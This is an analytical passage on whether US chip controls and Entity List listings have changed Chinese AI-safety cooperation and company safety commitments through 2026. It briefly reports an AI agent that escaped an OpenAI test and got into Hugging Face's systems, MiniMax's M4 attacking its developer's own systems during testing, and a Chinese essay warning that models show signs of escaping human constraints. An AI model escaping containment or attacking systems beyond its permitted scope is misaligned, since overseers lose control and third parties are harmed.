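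There is contrary evidence from Singapore, where scientists met in May 2026 to agree on research priorities. People from Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, contributed to the resulting document, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Being on the list evidently does not rule out this kind of participation, at least in a third country.

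### Counts of meetings and joint papers

Between 2022 and spring 2024, China and Western countries held eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues devoted to AI, but only two focused on frontier safety and governance. IDAIS met once in 2023, twice in 2024, and once each in 2025 and 2026. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but they rule out a general collapse of unofficial contact after the controls began.

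Joint research papers are easier to count than private meetings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined AI safety papers by researchers in the United States. Since 2017, when China overtook Britain, their foreign co-authors have most often been in China, though most of the papers had no foreign co-author.

China kept its lead through the Huawei restrictions of 2019 and 2020, which suggests that trade disputes don't quickly end scientific cooperation. But the figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they stop just as the countrywide chip controls were starting to take effect. Papers also take months or years to write and publish, so those from 2022 mostly reflect work begun before the controls. The data show that China was an important partner when the controls arrived, but not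 what happened afterward.

### Who attends, and what organisers leave out

Experts in both countries who think contact is pointless or dangerous mostly stay away from these dialogues, so those who attend don't represent expert opinion as a whole. The same few Chinese participants, such as Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Fu, attend repeatedly. According to China Focus, the Americans who take part and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work in largely separate professional circles.

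Organisers also choose subjects that are safe to discuss. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that would not spread knowledge of how to build dangerous AI or reveal how capable a country's systems are. They recommended regulation, red lines, developers' safety practices and some technical safety methods, but did not list chip controls. Guest had earlier written a guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), with Michael Aird and Fynn Heide, who now runs the forum behind IDAIS. Chips may therefore be missing from many records because organisers deliberately left them out, in which case their absence is not evidence that Chinese participants don't care about them.

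Chinese organisers do mention the controls in public. Introducing a 2026 podcast on unofficial dialogue, Tsinghua CISS listed "expanding controls" and a lack of trust among the conditions such meetings now face, and presented these as reasons to keep talking.

Documents written for other purposes provide one check for selection bias. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents from before mid-2024. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy.

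This makes it less likely that the agreement at IDAIS was only politeness towards foreigners. But the overlap was strongest on matters such as transparency and reliability, which most users of AI care about, rather than on the extreme risks that the scientists discussed. The researchers also graded the overlap by their own judgement, without formally measuring how consistently they did so.

Even widespread agreement among experts would not commit Beijing to anything. Ryan Hass says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that he has heard scepticism about unofficial dialogues inside and outside the US government. His Brookings colleague Kyle Chan, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), thinks official talks matter even if they are limited at first, because they show a "green light from the top in China".

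## Safety commitments by Chinese AI companies under US trade restrictions

The United States has put some Chinese AI companies that made safety promises on the Entity List. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is the best single case for judging whether a listing changes a company's conduct. Eight months before BIS listed it, the company promised to manage severe risks from its models. It missed the deadline for its most important promise, but so did several companies that BIS had not listed. In 2026, it delayed publishing a model so that it could run safety tests.

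### Zhipu's promise and the US listing

On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University and develops the GLM family of language models. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies beforehand.

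The signers promised to decide which severe risks would be intolerable, test their models for those risks, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company that trails the leaders could therefore argue that its models don't count, and a chip shortage would strengthen that excuse.

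On 15 January 2025, BIS announced in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that it was adding Zhipu to the Entity List. In the Federal Register rule (2025), BIS names Zhipu and nine affiliates and accuses them of advancing China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The rule gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge the accusation. Suppliers now need a licence to provide Zhipu with anything covered by US export law, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

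The rule does not mention Zhipu's safety pledge, and a company has no obvious way to get off the list through good conduct on safety. The committee that decides who is listed can add a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

Zhipu replied the same night that the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business. It also said it would keep competing globally while "adhering to the highest safety standards", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. The reply did not mention the Seoul commitments. Geopolitechs reported that BIS had also given Zhipu a stricter designation covering more foreign-made goods, but Zhipu's entry in the published rule does not include one.

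Zhipu was still able to raise money after the US put it on a trade restriction list. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, Zhipu sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion.

### The missed deadline

Zhipu did not publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit. In December 2025 it was still one of six signers without one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The other five were MiniMax and 01.AI from China, Mistral from France, Inflection from the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies worldwide had frameworks by then. METR names 12 companies with frameworks, none of them Chinese.

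The Entity List explains little of Zhipu's failure to meet the deadline. Zhipu had almost eight months to write its framework before it was listed and less than a month afterwards. The listing may have removed any remaining incentive to finish, but the other five companies also missed the deadline, and they had not been blacklisted.

MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would discourage cooperation. But MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February, three weeks after the listing, as part of a new group of signers (MLex, 2025). The blacklisting of Zhipu, a Chinese company that had already signed, evidently did not deter them. Signing required little of them, though, as neither company produced the framework that was due within days.

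### China's own commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments, organised by an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The signers included Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax and 01.AI. Several signers, including Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime, were already on the Entity List. Being listed did not stop them from making safety promises, though signing a Chinese pledge required no contact with foreigners.

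Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because some of the language is identical. But the Chinese commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), are much weaker on severe risks.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Define levels of severe risk that would be intolerable, explain the choice and give examples | Set "realistic" risk baselines, which each company chooses for itself |
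| Testing before release | Assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | Have experts try to make the model misbehave before each release or update |
| Outside review | Consider results from independent evaluators and governments, as appropriate, and explain what part outsiders play | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders", with no particular evaluator |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | No such promise |
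| Publication | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclose safety measures and a model's limits, with no deadline |

The biggest difference is that the Chinese companies did not promise to halt. A company could therefore find a dangerous ability, report it and release the model anyway. Singer suggests that Beijing may have thought red lines were too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

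The Chinese and Seoul promises also differ on testing. The Chinese text emphasises a model's reasoning and its performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law, so a company could keep its promise by checking that its medical chatbot gives sound advice. The text never mentions weapons or uses the phrase "severe threats", although Singer describes both sets of promises as commitments to look for such threats. It goes further than the Seoul text on the security of data and computer infrastructure, and it asks for "appropriate safety measures" when companies publish open models.

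According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, followed up by asking the signers to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references. This made the pledge more than symbolic, though the companies faced no penalty for ignoring it.

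In July 2025 CAICT and other members of China's new AI safety network released a revised version of the December commitments. Secrss' bilingual *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds promises to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings and to share experience internationally. But it drops a line about studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, the closest the companies had come to promising work on loss of control, and it still contains no promise to halt.

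AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called DeepSeek's absence from this second round conspicuous. The absence is weak evidence of a retreat, because research institutions issued the July text and it lists no company signers.

The most detailed Chinese framework of that summer, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sets out how a developer should monitor and manage frontier risks. The two organisations also published test results for Chinese and foreign models, and the laboratory used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The framework doesn't bind any company, but it makes it harder for Zhipu or MiniMax to cite a lack of Chinese expertise as a reason for not having one.

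### What the companies did in 2026

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the parameters of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test the model with vetted security partners.

Z.ai also published the model's scores. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-defended software. Z.ai's previous model had scored 24.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew more than the developers intended.

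This is good evidence that Z.ai acted on its Seoul pledge, because it accepted a delay to one of its most important products. The blacklisted company had now carried out the testing part of the pledge, either on its own initiative or at its government's prompting. But it set no public threshold that would have stopped the release, and customers could already use the model through Z.ai's own service. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organisations, whereas Z.ai's main precaution was temporary, and the parameters were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

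The delay is a little surprising, because Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, had argued a month earlier that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*), and policy analysts were warning that new rules might be imminent (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Z.ai may have wanted to show regulators that it could restrain itself.

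Two more companies followed in December, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). MiniMax said its M4 model had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and had attacked the company's own systems during testing. The company left some abilities out of the public version and said it would offer them only to a few Chinese research institutions.

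DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The policy resembles the framework that the Seoul commitments call for, though DeepSeek was not on METR's list of signers. It was only days old, so it is too early to tell whether DeepSeek will follow it. MiniMax's restrictions are already in effect, although the description of M4's capabilities comes from the company itself.

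### Comparing companies on and off the list

Z.ai is on the Entity List and MiniMax apparently is not, yet their records are similar. Both signed the Seoul and Chinese commitments, failed to publish a framework on time, and restricted a model once it became good at hacking. DeepSeek and Moonshot also appear to be off the list. DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments and now has a risk policy, but Moonshot was not among the first signers of either set.

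Nothing in these cases suggests that a listing makes a company less careful, but there are too few of them to rule it out, and BIS didn't choose companies at random. MLex connected Zhipu's listing to the company's close ties to the Chinese government. A company with such ties may be more willing to sign a pledge the government likes, which could hide any drop in caution caused by the listing.

US restrictions also affect the companies that BIS left off the list. Insiders cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) said the remote access rule of November 2026 could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until 2027. They also thought that losing all foreign computing power could lengthen the time between Moonshot's flagship releases from six months to a year or more. Comparing the two companies therefore can't show how either would behave without chip controls.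 At most, it shows the effect of being listed in addition to those controls.

Chinese regulation also affects both groups. Compulsory registration, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* compares to licensing, deals mainly with content, so it is a better explanation for why companies have safety staff than for a delay over hacking ability. The October 2026 proposal from two Chinese ministries, which is closer to frontier risk, would ban exports of AI tools that generate malicious code and restrict those that discover vulnerabilities.

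State encouragement may explain why so many companies signed. Singer notes that in 2019 and 2020 the same industry alliance helped draft recommendations and a pledge that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects a voluntary promise to become law has good reason to sign early, whether or not it can buy American chips.

### Access to evaluators, partners and forums

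A listing restricts what Americans may supply to an organisation but does not forbid them from talking to it. The boundary can be unclear in practice, because explaining a test in detail might count as transferring technology. AI Frontiers raised this problem after BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, and predicted a "chilling effect".

The academy's listing was awkward for anyone who wanted cooperation on AI safety, because the academy had co-hosted the 2024 scientists' meeting on AI red lines and had helped found China's AI safety network a month before it was listed. AI Frontiers called the listing a stumbling block but did not identify any project that the listing had stopped.

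Foreign evaluators can still test the models of blacklisted companies if the parameters are public. CAISI tested the abilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, using its own evaluations and results the company had published. American and British government institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this on 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes with their safeguards off.

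Researchers can run tests like these without the developer's help, but testing a model that is already public comes too late to stop its release. Testing an unreleased model requires closer contact with the developer, which a listing is more likely to affect. An American laboratory might have to share its methods with Z.ai or explain how to fix a weakness, and its lawyers could reasonably hesitate to allow that.

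The Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese organisations on technical standards, as Siddiqui and colleagues note. A similar exemption could cover safety testing.

Open models have also made it possible to help without formal contact. When an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test in 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, one of Z.ai's open models helped contain it, according to Xiao.

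Some barriers to foreign evaluators now come from the Chinese side. MiniMax offers M4's restricted abilities only to Chinese institutions, so a foreign laboratory could not test them even though Washington has apparently not blacklisted the company. The ministries' October proposal would also require companies to register specified AI exports in advance.

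## Separating the effect of the controls from other causes

We can see what China did while the chip controls were in force. The effect of the controls is the difference between that and what China would have done without them, which nobody can observe.

The Lima statement of November 2024 is compatible with the controls having either reduced or increased cooperation. China accepted it with the controls fully in place, so they did not prevent it. Without them, Xi might have agreed a year earlier at Woodside, or accepted a broader pledge that also covered early-warning systems. In that case, the controls reduced cooperation. But he might instead have seen less need for a deal with a friendlier Washington, in which case the controls helped.

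Researchers can partly separate the effect of the controls from other causes by comparing how Beijing acted after the US tightened the rules with how it acted after the US loosened them. They can also compare its reaction to the chip rules with its reaction to other American actions it resents.

### The 60 days after each change

In this count, engagement moves forward if the two governments hold official talks on AI or reach an agreement about its risks. It moves back if China cancels or refuses such talks, or withdraws from an agreement. The last column shows whether the two presidents met in person during the same 60 days.

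| Change in the rules | Direction | Official engagement within 60 days | Presidents met |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first countrywide controls | Tightened | No change | Yes |
| October 2023, first major revision | Tightened | Forward (Woodside) | Yes |
| December 2024, memory and equipment | Tightened | No change | No |
| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | Tightened | No change | No |
| April 2025, H20 restriction | Tightened | No change | No |
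| May 2025, Diffusion Rule withdrawn | Eased | No change | No |
| July 2025, H20 reversal | Eased | No change | No |
| September 2025, Entity List ownership rule | Tightened | No change | Yes |
| November 2025, ownership rule suspended | Eased | No change | No |
| January 2026, H200 rule | Eased | No change | No |
| November 2026, remote access rule | Tightened | Forward so far (Shenzhen) | Yes |

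Chinese engagement on AI safety increased after two of the seven tightenings of the controls and after none of the four easings, and it never clearly decreased. Hardly anyone believes that Washington could get more cooperation by restricting more chips, as a literal reading of these counts would imply.

Chance could easily produce this pattern. If the two advances had fallen at random among the 11 periods, both would have followed tightenings about 38% of the time (7/11 × 6/10). Several periods also overlap, so there are fewer than 11 independent cases.

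The presidential meetings in the last column explain the pattern better than the chip rules do. The presidents met during four of the seven periods after a tightening and none of the periods after an easing, and both advances came at those meetings. The Woodside and Shenzhen meetings took place around the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC), whose dates governments fix long in advance. BIS issued five of the seven tightenings between late September and early December, close to summit season, so a meeting was often due soon after a new rule.

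The result also depends on the 60-day window. The Beijing summit, where Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks, began 119 days after the H200 rule, so a 120-day window would include an advance after one of the four easings.

Washington also chooses when to change the rules, and it may take diplomacy into account. BIS released the December 2024 controls two weeks after Biden met Xi in Lima. If officials tend to hold back rules that would derail a meeting, we mostly observe the less disruptive ones, and the controls look less harmful than they are. This is less of a concern for the November 2026 rule. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) links the tougher line to the scandal at Nvidia, whose timing did not depend on diplomacy. Better relations can also lead Washington to ease controls, as when BIS suspended the ownership rule after Trump and Xi agreed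 to a trade truce in South Korea.

Two of the entries could also be wrong. China agreed in August 2024 to a second round of AI talks, which never took place under Biden. If Beijing privately dropped the talks because of the December rule, that entry should count as a step back. The same goes for the exchange promised for November 2026 if the remote access rule delayed it.

Some apparent advances also have little to do with frontier risk. Two days after the remote access rule came out, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI. But the remarks quoted in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) are about successful start-ups and new models reaching millions of households. Counting such speeches would greatly overstate progress on AI safety.

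### When Beijing gives a reason for stopping talks

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Within days, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures explicitly in response to the visit, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal migrants, criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs.

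Climate change is the closest parallel to AI safety on the list. Beijing stopped talks on it even though it is a shared danger unrelated to Taiwan.

In July 2024 China did something similar with nuclear weapons. Its foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, was asked why China had not agreed to another round of arms control talks. He said that American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged the political atmosphere, so China would "hold off", and that responsibility "fully lies with the US" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists two packages that Washington had approved the month before, $300 million of fighter-jet parts and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions.

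Earlier in the same briefing, a Bloomberg reporter asked Lin about possible new American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chip sales. Lin condemned "malicious attempts to block and suppress China's semiconductor industry" and urged other countries to resist, but did not threaten to halt any talks. The comparison is useful because the speaker, the day and the state of relations were the same, and only the grievance differed. Six weeks later, China agreed to the second round of AI talks.

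However, China may have been reluctant to hold arms control talks all along and used Taiwan as a convenient explanation. The Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reports that Bonnie Jenkins, a US official, told the Senate on 15 May 2024 that China had already declined another meeting. That was before Washington approved the June arms packages for Taiwan, but after it had approved two others over the winter. Even so, the explanation shows which US actions Beijing wants Washington to believe will lead China to refuse talks.

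An equivalent statement about AI talks and chips is hard to find. In Xinhua's report, the foreign ministry responded to the November 2026 rule by promising "necessary measures" and did not mention the AI dialogue. The commerce ministry's statement, published by Global Times, called for a return to consultation and did not mention the dialogue either. The closest lead is a Bloomberg report from the end of August, which Deccan Chronicle published as *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). But setting terms for a dialogue is different from refusing one, and the two governments held the talks three weeks later.

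This silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of the period there were no AI talks to suspend. There were none when BIS issued its rules in 2022 and 2023. When it issued the December 2024 rule, the Geneva channel was dormant and Biden had seven weeks left in office. Only the November 2026 rule came when Beijing had a new dialogue it could have cancelled, and Beijing did not cancel it. Beijing may also prefer to answer trade restrictions with trade restrictions, as it has done with rare earths. In that case, the chip controls could make its negotiators less forthcoming without leading to an announcement.

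### The dispute over model copying

The distillation accusations in the summer of 2026 again tested how much friction the talks could withstand. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, US officials accused the company of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable 5. BIS was also investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot had obtained advanced American chips illegally, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft.

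Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that the administration had considered listing Chinese AI laboratories because of the risks of their open models. Such a listing would have turned a safety concern into a trade restriction, which Chinese critics already suspect Washington of doing.

In CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was common in both countries. The ministry told Washington to correct its "hegemonic mindset" and threatened "all necessary measures" in response to any real harm, but it also asked the United States to "strengthen dialogue and communication on AI". China probably would not have made that request if it were looking for an excuse to leave the talks.

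Analysts quoted by CTV News warned that the threats could unravel the AI dialogue. On the day of the accusation, AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) cited five people who expected the talks to take place before Xi's visit to Washington. They did, so the threats at least didn't stop China from attending. But Washington had only threatened sanctions, so the episode doesn't show how Beijing would have reacted if BIS had put Moonshot on the Entity List.

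Companies were more cautious than the government. That July, Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting group of advisers to the US Congress. Observers told Razdan (2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*) that this signalled a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. The visitors were on a fact-finding trip, not discussing safety tests, but the refusal suggests that a dispute can reduce companies’ contact with foreigners while official talks continue, which a count of official meetings would not show.

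### Politics, bureaucracy and bargaining power

American politics explains much of the stop-start pattern. The Trump administration let the talks lapse in 2025, and even after restarting them it wanted a limited agreement. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China is therefore not responsible for all of the agreement's vagueness. However, the agreement also followed weeks of calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

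Asia Society offers an explanation that has little to do with either government's wishes. It argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models are not the officials with authority. CAISI, for example, has the US government's deepest expertise in testing but cannot block a model's release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China has at least half a dozen ministries and agencies with a stake in AI, but no body with clear power to assess frontier models.

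According to the same analysis, the Geneva channel ended mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, so no technical institution was left to continue it. This is compatible with the account that Trump's team wasn't interested, since a working group of technical experts might have been harder to drop.

Bureaucratic weakness is a good explanation for slowness in carrying out agreements, but it doesn't explain missed meetings well, because presidents can agree to an incident channel long before anyone decides who will staff it. The weakness would also have been a problem without chip controls, though a government that badly wanted an agreement would presumably have fixed some of it by now.

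Talks on military AI face an additional obstacle. CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* argues that China's armed forces do not want to talk, and that the foreign ministry cannot easily speak for them because they belong to the Communist Party, not the state. That could explain why the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions remained so vague, regardless of what BIS had done three days earlier.

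China's bargaining position had also improved by late 2026. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, told Reuters that Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said Beijing had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. According to AsiaOne's report of the summit, withheld concessions give Beijing leverage if Washington gets tougher. A government following this strategy would attend every meeting and carry out its promises slowly.

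The effect of the controls is hard to separate from other causes here. Beijing may be holding back on its commitments partly as insurance against the next chip rule, but it may equally be doing so because of tariffs or Taiwan. At Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks, and the Chinese readout did not mention chips.

### China's own concern about frontier risk

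The chip rules barely changed between January and November 2026, yet in those months the two governments went from having no official AI talks to agreeing on a regular dialogue. A delayed reaction to the January easing might explain some of this, but gratitude probably doesn't explain much, because Beijing was turning away most of the chips it allowed.

Anthropic's Mythos model better explains why the talks restarted. MacCarthy and Schonander call its announcement on 7 April the turning point. Anthropic's programme that lets others use the model to repair their software grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese banks and power companies therefore faced the same new danger but could not use the model to defend themselves. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves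 US security interests* that high-level concern rose in both capitals after the release.

The American government had also changed its mind, so the restart doesn't reflect Chinese willingness alone. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat quoted by Chow, used to handle export controls at the embassy in Beijing. She wanted talks because they would show Washington where Chinese AI was heading and what its weaknesses were.

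Chinese concern had sources besides an American model. By August, Z.ai had a system so skilled at hacking that the company delayed publishing its parameters. Xiao adds that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai had begun to speak publicly about AGI and the need to evaluate its safety. In May, Singer had already concluded that the belief that extreme risks should be taken seriously was "no longer one-sided", as it had been in 2024.

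In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay came six months after the Beijing summit, so it cannot have caused the restart. China has diplomatic reasons to sound responsible, but Qiushi is written for Party officials, and a warning meant only for foreigners would more likely have appeared in China Daily.

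The controls may still have had an effect. Rising fear may have made Beijing willing to talk despite its resentment over chips, and it might have offered more without that resentment.

### Scoring the two arguments

Critics of the controls and those who think talks can continue alongside them make different predictions, and the answer depends on what one measures.

| | If the controls reduce cooperation | If they do not prevent it | Which did better |
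|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | China cancels or downgrades meetings after a new rule | China keeps coming | The second |
| Agenda | Complaints about chips displace frontier risk | The parties discuss risk anyway | The first in 2024, probably the second in 2026 |
| Agreement | China refuses specific commitments while the rules are tight | Agreements depend on other things | The second, narrowly |
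| Performance | Promises stall after a new rule | Promises proceed on their own schedule | Too early to tell |

The clearest result is that China attended the meetings at Bletchley and Woodside soon after one major chip rule and received Trump in Shenzhen soon after another. McGuire's prediction that even tighter controls would not "preclude" cooperation on safety has held up so far.

The critics' best evidence comes from the agenda. According to several American accounts, Chinese complaints about export controls took up much of the Geneva meeting. Chips were less prominent in 2026, but the rules were looser by then, so the critics can say they expected this.

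The Lima statement is evidence against the critics' claim that the controls made agreement harder. The September 2026 agreement followed an easing of the controls and fits either view. The outcome at Shenzhen was vaguer than the September agreement and came three days after a tightening, as critics would predict. But one would also expect a vague outcome from a president who had said he didn't want more guardrails and a Chinese military that doesn't want to talk.

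Whether the two countries follow through matters most and is hardest to measure. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they had signed nothing on AI four months after the Beijing summit. By early December, nobody had announced the November exchange, and the incident channel still had no publicly known staff. If the exchange takes place in early 2027 with the remote access rule still in force, the critics' case will be weaker. If Beijing delays it until Washington relaxes the rule, the critics will have direct evidence for their case, which they now lack.

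The other side also makes a stronger claim, that a larger American lead makes Beijing more cooperative, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that controls and talks can coexist. China agreed to the regular dialogue and the incident channel two months after Kimi K3 had shown how close Chinese models were to the American frontier, and eight months after Washington had loosened the controls. The large lead in hacking that Mythos had given the United States could still explain the agreement, since hacking was the ability that worried both governments most. But GLM-5.3 narrowed that lead in August, and Beijing still came to the talks in September. Its decision is easier to explain if it was worried about the technology than if it negotiates only because it is behind.
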